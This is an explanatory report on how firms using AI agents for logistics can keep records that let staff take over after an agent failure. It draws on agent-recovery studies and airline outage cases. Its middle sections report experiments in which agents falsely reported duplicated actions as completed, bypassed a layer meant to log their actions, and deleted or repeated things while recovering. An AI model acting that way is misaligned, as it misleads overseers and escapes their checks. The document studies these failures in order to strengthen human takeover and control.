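# Keeping AI-run logistics legible enough for people to take over after a failure

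## What AI agents do in logistics, and what taking over by hand involves

Logistics is the work of getting goods from suppliers to customers. It includes buying, storing and moving the goods, and tracking where they are and who is waiting for them. People have long done this tracking themselves, first on paper and then in databases, but companies are now handing parts of it to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans actions, such as booking a truck, and carries them out through tools, with limited human approval of each step.

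AI agents can break down, or keep running while making mistakes. The goods still have to move, so someone has to find out what the agent promised and to whom, see which jobs it left half done, and continue by telephone and spreadsheet. How well this works depends a good deal on the records the agent leaves. Nobody appears to have measured such a takeover in a working supply chain, so the evidence comes from ordinary computer outages, incidents with agents in other industries, and experiments on people who work alongside automation.

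### How an order moves

A regional food distributor, invented here for illustration, buys from farms and manufacturers, keeps stock in a warehouse, and sells to restaurants, schools and small shops. Its AI agents handle 40 orders an hour. Its staff can handle 15 an hour by hand, which is the firm's manual capacity, the amount of work per hour that people can do without the automated system. Working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, the agents handle 80,000 orders a year. *Salt distributor deploys AI to automate 30,000 orders a year* (Peachey, 2026) describes a Scottish firm, Peacock Salt, whose new agent is designed to handle about 30,000. The invented distributor's volume is larger, but less than three times as large.

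An order passes through six steps, and the record of it usually moves between systems as it goes.

| Step | What happens | Where the record usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A restaurant asks for goods, and someone turns the request into product codes, quantities, prices and a delivery date | Enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the firm's central business database |
| Stock allocation | The firm reserves particular stock for the order, so that nobody sells it twice | ERP or warehouse management system |
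| Picking | Warehouse workers collect the goods and stack them for loading | Warehouse management system |
| Carrier booking | The firm finds a truck, its own or a haulier's, and agrees times | Transport management system |
| Delivery | The driver hands over the goods and the customer signs | Transport management system |
| Invoice | The firm bills the customer for what arrived | ERP or accounting system |

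Behind this runs a second cycle, replenishment, in which the distributor sends purchase orders to its own suppliers before the shelves run empty.

Each of these databases is a system of record, the one the firm treats as the authority on its orders, stock, shipments or bookings. Together they should give the state of the business: what is where, what is promised to whom, and what is under way. The awkward part is the open commitments, which are actions that somebody has begun or promised but not finished. For example, an agent might request a truck at 3:10 and stop at 3:15, before the haulier has confirmed. A dispatcher who books again may then get two trucks, while one who assumes the booking went through may get none.

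### Which steps agents carry out now

Food distributors have given agents a lot of their order entry. Restaurants order by email, text message, voicemail and handwritten note, and order-desk staff used to enter all of these orders by hand. Choco, a software company, sells an agent that does this, and OpenAI's *Choco automates food distribution with AI agents* (2026) puts the volume at more than 8.8 million orders a year. Distributors can switch on an "Autopilot" mode, which processes an order automatically when the agent's confidence passes a threshold and leaves edge cases to people. OpenAI supplies the models and published this as a customer story, so the numbers are partly advertising. The reported error rate, "below 1–5%", is also hard to interpret. If 5% meant one order in twenty, the invented distributor would get two wrong orders every hour.

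People who take over from an ordering agent need to know what each customer means. Choco's engineering chief, Narbeh Mirzaei, says that reading the messages was easier than working out which product each customer meant, in which unit and on which days. That knowledge "lived in the heads of order desk reps". Pepper, which sells a similar agent, gives an example from a customer called The Ice Cream Depot. The firm stocks vanilla in six formats, and the agent has learned that when one account asks for vanilla, it means the 11.4-litre one. Five or six sales staff now check the orders the agent prepares instead of keying them in line by line. If the agent stops, whoever sits at the desk needs a list of what each customer means by "vanilla", but there may be no list to print if the agent works that out afresh from past orders each time.

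In November, GrubMarket launched an agent for food distributors' purchase orders (GrubMarket, 2026). It drafts orders from supplier documents, and staff can review each draft before creating an order, according to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors' Purchase Orders* (2026).

Agents handle more of the process in freight. C.H. Robinson, an American company, arranges about 37 million shipments a year between shippers and hauliers. In March, C.H. Robinson (2026) announced that it had hundreds of agents working on pricing, orders, appointments, truck capacity, tracking, documents and invoices, and that they processed an order in 90 seconds. By October it was extending them to global freight, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026). Slides from May (C.H. Robinson, 2026) show one type of agent for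 each step from quote to settlement, with a planning layer above them. The human account teams mostly set the pricing strategy, configure the models that create orders and appointments, and deal with exceptions. For instance, when a shipment has no pickup confirmation, an agent asks the haulier whether the truck collected it. A simple yes goes into the tracking record, but a more complicated answer, such as that the goods were not ready, may be passed to a person.

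These agents work inside Navisphere, the transport management system that FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere* describes as the heart of the company's operations. This helps with a takeover because staff already know the system, but it also means the agents write to the same records staff would fall back on.

The trucking company C.H. Robinson also provides a rare real figure for manual capacity. Its North American trucking division gets about 600,000 requests for price quotes a year. In FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?*, the company's finance chief says that people could respond to about 60% to 65% of them, and that an agent now responds to all. Working by hand therefore left about 210,000 to 240,000 requests a year without a useful answer. The invented distributor is in a worse position, because its staff can handle only 15 of 40 orders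 by hand, or 38%. The C.H. Robinson figure also describes staff who did the job every day, and the same office might manage less after a year or two of letting agents do it. Falling short is more serious for the distributor, since an unhandled order can leave a school kitchen without food, while an unanswered quote request loses a sale.

### Flowr, a supermarket design

Company announcements seldom show what an agent's output looks like, but *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) does, for a system that restocks supermarkets. The team first wrote down how people do the job. Category managers pull sales data into spreadsheets, weekly or monthly, and estimate demand. Store and warehouse staff check stock against minimum levels. Procurement staff calculate quantities, write purchase orders, and chase suppliers by email and phone. Coordinators at the distribution centre decide which shop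 gets what, and on which truck. The system assigns this work to five agents (forecasting, inventory, ordering, supplier contact and delivery planning), and a sixth watches for exceptions such as late suppliers. One supply chain manager oversees all six through a single plain-language interface, and must approve supplier orders and dispatch plans before they take effect.

Bandara and colleagues built this as a proof of concept with a large supermarket chain and evaluated two of the six agents, only while they were running. Supply chain managers scored the ordering agent's purchase orders at 4.7 out of 5 and the delivery plans at 4.6. The plans cut driving distance by about 16% compared with the manual baseline.

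Still, the sample output is useful for thinking about a takeover. In one line, the agent orders 1,100 bags of basmati rice from a substitute supplier. The line gives the price and delivery date, notes that the usual supplier's reliability score was 0.71 (the agent's instructions set the minimum at 0.75), records that the substitute costs 10.9% more, and is marked for human review. A buyer who had never seen the order could understand it from that line, but would still need to check a different agent's log to find out whether the substitute supplier had agreed to deliver.

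The approval step probably helps too, because a manager who has approved an order has at least seen it once. The staffing is more worrying, because several teams did this work by hand and Flowr leaves one manager with one interface. If the interface fails along with the agents, that manager has to take over all of the work without being able to see it.

### How common this is

The best recent figures on adoption come from a survey of nearly 2,000 warehouse and supply chain professionals in 21 countries, conducted by a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the company Mecalux. Mecalux sells warehouse systems, so it has an interest in high adoption figures, and it gave the laboratory its seed funding, according to the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics. The survey is still usable, but it relies on respondents' own reports, and nobody inspected the warehouses.

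In the survey reported in Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational Decisions* (2026), some 56% of organisations say they have agentic AI in large-scale deployment or full integration, though about three in four applications have been at their current stage for less than a year. Agents decide on inventory movements without human approval in 51% of the agentic uses respondents described, and on data corrections in 42%. They are allowed to make commitments to customers in 22% and financial decisions in 12%.

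The survey's headline figure is that 57% of organisations expect AI to make or carry out over a quarter of their day-to-day warehouse decisions on its own by 2028. This is a forecast, and buyers of new technology are often optimistic. The same caution applies to the logistics company DHL's prediction, in MHW Magazine's *Logistics enters new AI era as systems begin acting autonomously*, that agents could reroute shipments around disruption in real time.

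Of the present-day figures, the 42% for data corrections matters most for a takeover. When an agent corrects a stock record, it changes what people will later believe about the stock, and unless the system keeps the old value, they cannot see that the value was ever different. Physical moves are easier to check because a person can go and look for the pallet.

### The vocabulary of continuity planning

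Organisations planned for computer failures long before language models existed, and their terms also apply to AI-run logistics. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) is the standard guide for US government systems.

A **recovery time objective** is the longest an activity may stay down before the harm becomes unacceptable. Suppose the distributor's trucks leave at 5 a.m., and picking and loading take six hours, so picking must start by 11 p.m. If order handling fails at 6 p.m., the firm has five hours to restore it and process the waiting orders.

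A **recovery point objective** is the maximum amount of recent data, measured in time, that the organisation can accept losing. If the distributor copies its order database once an hour, a crash just before the next copy erases the records of up to 40 orders. The customers who placed them won't know this and will still expect delivery.

A **manual workaround** is a way of doing the job without the system, such as a paper order form or a phone call to the haulier. A **runbook** is a set of written step-by-step instructions for carrying out or recovering an operation, including who may do what and whom to call.

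US government guidance on continuity planning includes manual work as a fallback. The government's template for businesses, *Business Continuity Plan* (2020), has a heading for manual workarounds alongside its recovery objectives. An older edition of the federal guide, *Contingency Planning Guide for Information Technology Systems* (Swanson, Wohl and colleagues), lists manual methods as an interim measure, along with moving to another site or using other equipment. *Business Continuity Planning Process Diagram*, also from the government, explains that manual workarounds let business continue while the computers are being restored. This advice suits a system that is plainly down and that everyone wants restored as it was. An AI agent may fail without being plainly down, and people may not want the same system back.

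### Three ways to fail

In the mildest case, **the agents stop but the data are sound**. This can happen when the model supplier has an outage or the firm's access expires. The order, warehouse and transport systems still open, and their records are accurate up to the agents' last entry. Staff need a list of open commitments with their deadlines, what the agents had learned about customers, and passwords that let them do what the agents did. Most of the danger comes from actions the agents had sent out but not yet recorded, as with the 3:10 truck.

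It is worse when **the agents run but nobody can trust their data or decisions**. The screens may look normal even if, for example, an agent has been allocating the same cheese to two customers since Monday. Someone must notice the problem and have the authority and means to switch the agents off. Staff then have to decide which records to believe. Last night's backup may contain the same mistakes, so a recovery point objective of an hour or a day helps little. The firm needs to find the last moment at which its records were right. It also needs evidence that the agents did not write, such as suppliers' own confirmations, signed delivery notes and a count of the shelves. Reconciliation, which means comparing records with each other and with the physical world and correcting the differences, is slow and needs the same people who are trying to take orders.

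Finally, **the firm can lose the agents and the records together**, through ransomware or a data centre failure. Staff then depend on copies that are stored elsewhere and open without the system. These need to include the day's orders, stock locations, phone numbers for customers and hauliers, blank forms, and the runbook, which is also lost if it exists only on the company network.

Staff will often not know at first which of these situations they are in. An agent that has stopped responding may have been making mistakes for an hour beforehand, and a team that assumes it was working correctly until it stopped will carry those mistakes into the manual work.

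### Two meanings of "legible"

People who want agents to keep good records tend to want them either for assigning blame or for helping whoever takes over see what to do next. The records needed for these two purposes overlap less than one might expect.

A person taking over needs a short, current list ordered by urgency, showing, for example, which truck is unconfirmed, when it leaves and the haulier's number. An investigator has weeks to read and needs a complete record, in time order, that nobody could have altered. A whiteboard listing unconfirmed trucks therefore works very well for the night shift but is of little use in court. Flowr's logs are closer to what an investigator needs, since Bandara and colleagues record all agent interactions and intermediate reasoning for "traceability and accountability". Such a step-by-step record of inputs, tool calls, results and written reasoning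 is called a trace. It serves as an audit trail when an organisation protects it so that others can establish responsibility.

Traces can be very long. OpenAI's story about Choco reports over 200 billion tokens (word fragments) processed and 8.8 million orders a year. It doesn't say whether both figures cover the same year and the same work, but if they do, that is about 23,000 tokens per order, which would take more than an hour to read. Much of this is presumably catalogue and order history that the model rereads for each order. Even a tenth of it would take more than six minutes to read, and a desk trying to get through 15 orders an hour has only four minutes for each.

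The two purposes overlap when the agents have run on bad data. Before the trucks leave, the night shift has to find out which stock figures an agent changed, when, and from what, so that it can tell which ones to distrust.

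## What information is enough to resume work

To do the next jobs correctly, a dispatcher who takes over from a stopped agent must know the state of the business and which job cannot wait. She also needs permission and passwords to act, the phone numbers of people who can confirm things, and instructions for work she may never have done by hand. These, together with the logs, make up the takeover record. The record can leave out much else, such as why an agent chose one haulier over another last week, unless that truck is still on the road.

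### Rebuilding the present from a snapshot and a log

A snapshot is a copy of the state at one moment, readable without the system that made it. An event log is a time-ordered list of what happened. To find out how things stand now, people or software start from the last snapshot and apply each later event in turn:

state now = last snapshot, changed by event 1, then by event 2, and so on to the latest event

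Suppose the invented distributor takes a snapshot every half hour, and its agents stop at 3:15 p.m., just before the next snapshot is due. The record for cheddar, in cases, might look like this.

| Time | Event | On the shelf | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:45 | Snapshot | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| 2:48 | Agent reserves 30 for a hospital | 120 | 70 | 50 |
| 2:55 | 24 cases arrive from the supplier | 144 | 70 | 74 |
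| 3:01 | Agent corrects the count down by 6 | 138 | 70 | 68 |
| 3:08 | Agent reserves 50 for a group of schools | 138 | 120 | 18 |

A clerk with only the snapshot would believe 80 cases were free. If she promised 50 of them to a caller, she would be 32 short.

A clerk with only the log would get the right answer, but slowly. If each order generates one event at each of its six steps, the distributor logs 240 events an hour and 480,000 a year. At ten seconds per event, a person would need about 1,300 hours to read a year's events, compared with 20 minutes for the 120 events since the snapshot. Software could replay the year quickly, but the failure may be in that software.

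The events also have to stay in order. If the log stores the 3:01 correction as "set the count to 138" and someone applies it before the 2:55 delivery of 24 cases, the total comes to 162 cases instead of 138.

Finally, the log has to survive whatever destroys the live database. With half-hourly snapshots and no separate log, a crash can erase up to 20 orders. Staff may find some of these in the email inbox, but an order placed by telephone may not be recorded anywhere else.

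Several designs for AI agents now rebuild state in this way. *ESAA* (2026) keeps an unchangeable log of intentions, decisions and effects, computes the current state from it, and checks the result by replaying the log. Its two case studies produced 49 and 86 events, fewer than the distributor would produce in half an hour. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) also stores every response from the model and its tools, so a replay needs no new model calls, which might return different answers. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a framework that keeps current status fields beside its log and recovers from a crash in under 20 milliseconds.

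This quick recovery restores only the agent's own memory. *L3M* (2026), which rebuilds an agent's session from a log, states the limit: "What this recovers is the conversation." The haulier keeps its own records, so restoring the distributor's software to 3:09 doesn't cancel a truck that an agent ordered at 3:10.

### An interrupted booking

At 3:05 p.m. the distributor's usual haulier cancels the refrigerated truck for tomorrow's 5 a.m. school deliveries. At 3:09 the agent writes an intent record, an entry it makes before attempting an action. This one is for booking one refrigerated truck from the backup haulier for the 5 a.m. school run, under request number 7731. The agent sends the request at 3:10 and stops running at 3:15. The log contains no confirmation of the booking.

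The backup haulier may never have received the request, or it may have booked the truck and sent a reply that got lost. The request may also still be in the haulier's queue and become a booking at 3:40. The dispatcher should book again only in the first case, but all three look the same from the distributor's office.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how AI agents handle this kind of uncertainty. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, made requests fail in controlled ways, and compared the agents' actions with a hidden ledger of what had taken effect. When a reply was lost but a check would show whether the action had taken effect, the six strongest models almost always checked first, and they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs.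 Typically they checked, found nothing, and sent it again.

The dispatcher also has to ask the haulier before she acts, but Li proves that checking alone cannot always tell her whether it is safe to book again. The original request may be lost, or it may arrive after a long delay. Until it arrives, every check shows no booking in either case. If the request is lost, she must eventually book again for the schools to get their food. Since she can't tell the two cases apart, she would book again at the same moment if the request were only delayed, and the delayed request would then bring another truck.

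She can avoid this if she knows the longest possible delay. Suppose the haulier guarantees to accept or reject every request within 30 minutes, and its booking screen runs five minutes behind. If she looks at 3:45 and sees nothing, she can safely book again. In Li's tests, waiting two minutes before checking left duplicates in 1% of runs when the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

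A unique request number works better. If the haulier carries out each numbered request at most once, the dispatcher can send request 7731 as often as she likes and still get one truck. When Li let agents attach such numbers to every action, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Resending a delayed request under its original number never caused a duplicate in 432 attempts. Both times an agent made up a new number for the retry, it caused a duplicate. The takeover record therefore has to show the number where a tired person can find it, and the runbook has to include an instruction to reuse it. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) prescribes querying under the same number when an agent may have bought something and never stored the receipt.

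Many hauliers probably have no such feature, particularly those that take bookings by email. A telephone call can partly replace it. The dispatcher can ask the haulier's clerk to look for request 7731 and to refuse it if it arrives later. Li's proof does not cover this call, because it applies only to people or agents who check and resend, and the call also changes what the haulier will do with the delayed request.

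What she should do depends on what the log contains.

| What the log contains | What she can conclude | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| No intent record | The agent never sent the request | Books a truck |
| Intent record, and proof that the request never left the firm | The haulier knows nothing about it | Closes the old request and books a truck |
| Intent record, but no reply | The haulier may or may not have a booking | Calls the haulier and quotes 7731 |
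| Intent record and confirmation | The haulier accepted the booking | Checks it again before the deadline if there is time |

The three rows without a confirmation follow *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents. In the uncertain case, it never treats a timeout, a missing response or a crash as evidence that nothing happened.

A missing intent record is reassuring only if the agent cannot act without writing one. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a small trial in which agents were supposed to send their actions through a layer that recorded a number for each. The agents bypassed this layer for 503 of 823 write requests when they could, but no such request got through when the software was set to reject them. The distributor should likewise have software reject any action that lacks an intent record, rather than just instruct the agent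 to write one.

A status screen that lags can be worse than no screen. The strongest models in Li's tests duplicated about 30% of actions that they could look up but not safely repeat, and only 13% of those they had no way to look up. Without a screen, they usually asked a human operator, who knew the actual status. In 90% of the runs where an agent had duplicated an action, it reported the task as completed, so the dispatcher should call the haulier even if the stopped agent reported no problems.

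If two trucks are already coming, she has to cancel one. Engineers call an action that offsets an earlier one a compensating action. There may be a cancellation fee, and she needs to know which bookings really exist. Trofimov and Novikov studied what agents did after their own code failed partway through a task, mostly in a simulated shopping app. They estimate that about 25% of the recoveries did harm. Of the 30 harmful recoveries they confirmed, 20 repeated an action, four deleted something and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. In three cases the agent emptied a shopping cart that had existed before it started. A dispatcher rushing to cancel a duplicate school truck could likewise cancel the only real one. Many of the models in this sample are old, and one small model supplied over half the cases, so the best current agents would probably do better.

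The request number should come from the ordering system. When a model supplied its own numbers in Trofimov and Novikov's trial, it tended to give a repeated action a new number, and the harm did not detectably fall. Comparing the content of requests can mistake a real second order for a duplicate, because a restaurant may want the same ten cases twice. In their sample, this method would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 bad recoveries, but in 30 runs it would also have matched actions that the task required.

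Software that handles all this automatically is still incomplete. *KedgeFlow* (2026) sets out similar rules for companies' agents, including allowing for late effects before retrying, but its current version doesn't provide complete crash recovery. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems from this year and finds that none removes the need to reconcile actions that have already reached an outside service, so for now someone still has to call the haulier to check what it received.

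### What the existing standard for goods covers

Logistics firms already have a common format for event logs. GS1's *EPCIS Standard* (2022) comes from an international body that also maintains barcode standards, and the same version is now an international standard, ISO/IEC's *EPC Information Services (EPCIS)* (2024). An EPCIS event describes something that happened to goods under five headings. For a pallet of cheddar leaving the distributor's warehouse, they might be:

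- what: pallet 881, holding 48 cases
- when: 4:52 a.m., with the time zone
- where: loading door 2
- why: the step "shipping", under purchase order 6120
- how: the condition of the goods, here 3°C according to a sensor

The standard also separates what someone observed from what people may assume afterwards. If a scanner reads a pallet at a door at 11:23 p.m., the scan records where the pallet was at that time. Anyone who says the pallet is still in the building an hour later is making an assumption, which GS1 describes as at best a statement of "what ought to be". It would help if a takeover record made the same distinction, so that a picker could tell whether a person scanned the cheese ten minutes ago or its location has only been assumed since Monday.

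EPCIS was designed to track goods, so it leaves out much of what the dispatcher needs. An event records a completed step, so the unconfirmed truck would not appear. Orders and agreements belong to a separate family of GS1 standards. An event can carry a purchase order number, but the quantities and dates the firm promised are in another system, which may be down. The "why" heading gives the business step, such as shipping, but not why an agent chose a substitute supplier. The standard fields can identify who is sending and receiving the goods, but not who approved a decision or how much an agent was allowed to spend. Firms can add their own fields for this information.

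EPCIS covers exceptions only partly. An event can record that an expected scan didn't happen, but it has no field for who must deal with the exception, or by when. EPCIS also keeps a record of corrections. If a firm records that it destroyed an item and later finds it in storage, it adds an error declaration, which repeats the original event, gives the time of the correction, and can include a reason and a link to the replacement event. The original stays in the log. An agent's stock corrections should work the same way, since agents often make them without human approval.

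Corrections also need links to the promises that depend on them. Suppose the 3:01 cheddar correction was wrong, and there were really 20 fewer cases. The free stock would be minus 2, and somebody would have to call the schools. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, recommends that every outside action be linked to the records that justified it. Staff who find a bad record can then list the actions it affected instead of rechecking the whole day. Of the 435 works in the survey, only 27 were found to have any rollback mechanism.

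### The backlog, and what to do first

The distributor receives 40 orders an hour and its staff can handle 15, so the backlog grows by 25 an hour. After six hours 240 orders have arrived, staff have handled 90, and 150 are waiting. Suppose the restored system can process 55 an hour. It still has to deal with 40 new orders an hour, so it reduces the backlog by only 15 an hour and needs 10 hours to clear it. In general:

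catch-up time = length of outage × (arrivals − manual capacity) ÷ (restored capacity − arrivals)

In this case, that is 6 × 25 ÷ 15 = 10 hours. The agents can clear the 150 in under three hours if they keep running and no orders arrive overnight, but picking for the morning trucks has to start at 11 p.m.

The time needed to clear the backlog depends heavily on the restored capacity. After an ordinary outage, the firm may be willing to run the system at full speed. After an agent has made mistakes, managers may want a person to check each order. If that limits the system to 45 orders an hour, catching up takes 30 hours, and at 40 an hour the backlog never shrinks. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) describes a similar queue in software teams, where agents write changes faster than people can check them. Wang and Liu expect the people responsible to rely more on summaries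 and quick approvals as the queue grows, which would be a poor way to supervise an agent that has just failed.

Working out what happened takes time from the same few staff who handle orders. If they spend the first hour reading logs, they handle 15 fewer orders, the backlog reaches 165, and catching up takes 11 hours. Calls to hauliers also take time. If each order needs one booking and hauliers usually take 15 minutes to confirm, about 10 bookings will be unconfirmed whenever the agents stop. At four minutes per call, the same time staff spend on an order, that's 40 minutes of one desk's work before anyone handles a new order.

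The record has to rank jobs by urgency. Suppose a third of the 240 orders, or 80, must leave on tomorrow's trucks, and staff have time to handle 90. Staff who can pick out the urgent orders can handle all 80 and 10 others. Staff who take orders as they come will handle about 30 of the urgent ones and leave 50 undone. If more than 90 orders are urgent, some will be late even with ranking, and the firm needs a rule agreed beforehand about who goes without, for example that small shops go without before hospitals do.

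The best measure of urgency is the last moment at which someone can still fix the problem. The school truck leaves at 5 a.m., but if no haulier will accept a booking after 8 p.m. the night before, the list should show 8 p.m. The agent can record this deadline when it makes the request, so that people don't have to compile the list after a failure, when they have the least time.

### Who may take over, and when

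Even a good list doesn't help a dispatcher who lacks the authority to act on it. Wang and Liu use "responsibility anchor" to mean the person or role with formal authority to accept the remaining risk of a decision. They distinguish two things a firm might want when that person is absent.

Takeoverability measures whether a newly authorised person can replace the anchor by identifying the current state, getting the necessary permissions, stopping dangerous agents, restoring service and assuming the responsibilities. Anchor-absence resilience measures whether the system can continue safely, cut back what it does, or wait in a controlled state until the anchor returns.

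A firm could have resilience without takeoverability, or the reverse. Suppose the distributor's logistics manager is on a four-hour flight when the agents begin to misbehave. If the agents stop making new commitments above a set value and continue with routine orders, the firm has some resilience. If the manager resigns and nobody else knows how to switch the agents off, it has little takeoverability. Flowr, a supermarket design with a single manager, would need both.

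Wang and Liu argue that both depend on recording knowledge, state, authority and emergency procedures outside people's heads and agents' memories. They also distinguish information that agents share from facts that someone with authority has accepted. For example, an agent may have inferred what a customer means by "vanilla" and copied that interpretation into every order for a year. A person taking over would want to know whether the customer ever confirmed it. The framework is an untested theory about software teams, so the two terms are mainly useful for deciding what to ask a logistics firm.

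*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) addresses the timing with a model in which errors come in clusters, because an agent that believes something false will act on it again. The expected rate of new errors is a baseline plus a contribution from each past error, which fades with time. For example, suppose an agent's baseline is one error every two hours, and each error adds one per hour to the rate, an increase that halves every hour. Just after two errors in quick succession, the rate is 2.5 per hour. After three hours without another error, it has fallen to 0.75.

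Using records of coding agents and of agents doing other multi-step tasks, Yan and colleagues found that models predicted later errors better when they included past ones. They then simulated a controller that could switch a project between a reliable but expensive human and a cheap agent. When the agent started in control, the human was in charge 0.9% of the time with the weakest error clustering they tried, and 73.6% of the time with clustering three times as strong. Making the human more expensive reduced the human's share, and making each handover more expensive led the controller to stay with whoever already had the job.

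The simulation's findings on the burden of handover support keeping a good takeover record. A firm will hesitate to stop its agents if it needs an hour to work out what they have been doing, but can stop them as a precaution if it needs only ten minutes. The simulation is less informative about when the distributor should act. It assumes that someone notices errors promptly, but a pallet of cheese allocated twice may go unnoticed until a customer complains. It also excludes emergency stops and assumes the effect of human checking. Still, the record should include recent errors and their times, since three errors in an hour mean something different from three in a month.

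### Resuming from live facts

Agents or their replacements could resume work by continuing from the old agent's transcript or by checking the current state of the project afresh. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Loop Engineering*. They work at MewDesign, which sells an AI design product, and describe five groups of tasks that coding agents carry out there, from planning to release. Each agent reads the shared project records, does its part, writes down the result with evidence, and stops. The agents don't pass private messages to each other.

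After an interruption, an agent rebuilds the current state from these records and from the running systems. Before acting, it checks whether the intended result already exists. It labels its entries by task, stage and version so that an agent retrying the task can recognise work already done. A person could follow the same procedure without reading the previous agent's reasoning. In the distributor's case, she would open the order, look for request 7731, call the haulier, and write the answer beside the request.

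Each approval in this design covers one exact version of the work, can be used only once, and lapses if the work changes. In the case Pang and colleagues describe in most detail, a change arrived after testing, and the system did not reuse the earlier approval and test results. For the distributor, a manager's approval of a truck at one price from one haulier would not cover a more expensive truck from another. The design also requires separate evidence that an action worked, because a deployment service once accepted a request before anything had changed. A haulier's automatic "request received" email is similarly weak evidence that a truck will come.

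Pang and colleagues examined 50 records from 26 work items. Three changes reached the test system with independent evidence that they were running, and two stopped before that. This shows that the method can work in one company, according to its own staff. Pang and colleagues ran no controlled trial that interrupted the agents and measured how well the work resumed. Software projects also keep most of their state in one place, where an agent can inspect it. Checking a distributor's state afresh takes longer because it is spread over other firms' computers, a warehouse floor and several moving trucks.

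### Candidate contents of the takeover record

Evidence from real outages, agent incidents or experiments could support or weaken each claim below. The list excludes fields that serve mainly to assign blame.

1. Staff need a snapshot of orders, stock and bookings that opens without the agents or the main database. Outages in which teams resumed just as quickly from customers' and hauliers' records would weaken this.
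2. They also need a log of every event since that snapshot, stored where the same failure cannot reach it. This matters less if firms can easily recover the missing orders from emails and phone calls.
3. A list of open commitments, ranked by the last time at which someone can still act, helps more than a complete history does. If people with the full log meet as many deadlines as people with the list, the claim is wrong.
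4. Every outside action needs an intent record with a unique request number, which the agent writes before it acts. Cases of staff double-booking or missing jobs because they couldn't tell what had gone through would support this.
5. For each kind of commitment, the record should name someone outside the firm who can confirm it, and show how far behind their information may be. If agents' own records prove accurate after real failures, staff can make fewer of these calls.
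6. Corrections must keep the old value, the time and the reason, with links to the promises that relied on them. Incidents in which an agent quietly changed or deleted records would show how much this matters.
7. Unusual decisions need a one-line reason. If people who read an agent's reasons decide no better, or become more willing to accept its mistakes, the reasons may do more harm than good.
8. What the agents have learned about customers belongs in a plain list that separates what a customer confirmed from what an agent inferred. Firms whose staff already know their customers well may not need it.
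9. The record should show who may approve what, who deputises for them, and which approvals are still valid. Delays caused by staff waiting for permission would support this.
10. Staff need their own working access to each system, and a way to stop the agents that doesn't depend on the agents. Failures in which people knew what to do but could not log in would support this.
11. A runbook, blank forms and phone numbers should exist on paper or on a separate device. If people who have lost the habit of manual work fail even with a good runbook, practice matters more than the document.
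12. The firm should keep a list of recent agent errors and a record of everything people did by hand. Managers can use the list to decide when to restart the agents, and the manual record should stop the agents from repeating finished work. Restarts that went smoothly without either would weaken this claim.

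## Case reports: airline and air traffic outages

Airlines provide some of the best-documented cases of people trying to resume work after their tracking software failed. Like the invented distributor with its trucks and cheese, an airline has to keep track of many crews and aircraft that move at once and depend on one another. Two large American airlines, Southwest in December 2022 and Delta in July 2024, lost track of their crews. In August 2023 the UK's air traffic service had to enter flight plans by hand, and the official review compared the manual rate with the automated one.

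These systems were all conventional programs, not AI agents, and they visibly crashed or fell behind. The cases are therefore better evidence about software that stops than about software that keeps running and makes bad decisions. There is also no comparison group, because nobody can rerun Delta's outage with better records. Firms that get through an outage with a whiteboard and some phone calls seldom attract an inquiry, so most of the published cases are ones that went badly.

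### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a faulty configuration file. The file made Falcon read memory outside its permitted area, which crashed Windows. Many machines then restarted, loaded the file again and crashed again. Customers had no setting to delay such files. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

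CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Machines that started up later were safe, but those already crashing needed attention one by one. Some recovered after several restarts on a network connection, which gave them a chance to download the corrected file. On the others, someone had to start Windows in a restricted repair mode and delete the faulty file.

Disk encryption slowed the repairs. On machines protected by BitLocker, Microsoft's encryption tool, the technician also had to type a 48-digit recovery key, which is different for every machine. Several organisations kept these keys on servers that had also crashed, so they had to repair those servers before the machines that depended on them. If a key server's own disk was encrypted, they needed a copy of its key from somewhere else.

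This supports keeping access details where the same failure can't reach them. It also shows that any system needed to unlock others has to be restored first. The distributor would have the same trouble if it kept its passwords for hauliers' booking sites only in its order database.

The outage also affected freight. FedEx reported substantial disruption across its networks and warned of late parcels. UPS said that some of its computers in the United States and Europe had problems, and the Baltic Hub container terminal in Gdańsk, Poland, also reported problems. The companies didn't explain in these brief statements how staff kept goods moving.

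More is known about airports, where some of the manual work went well. Airlines in India wrote boarding passes by hand. At Charleroi airport, near Brussels, staff checked passengers in manually until other software took over that morning, and delays were minimal. Check-in works on paper because a clerk can deal with one passenger at a time. Assigning pilots to the next day's aircraft is much harder to do on paper because each assignment affects the others.

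### How Delta lost track of its crews

Airlines cancelled 5,078 flights worldwide on 19 July, or 4.6% of those scheduled. Most US carriers recovered fairly quickly. American Airlines was largely back to normal by that evening and cancelled only 51 mainline flights the next day, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta*. United cancelled about 1,500 flights in all, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta cancelled about 7,000 over five days, delayed more than 10,000 others, and didn't return to normal until 25 July.

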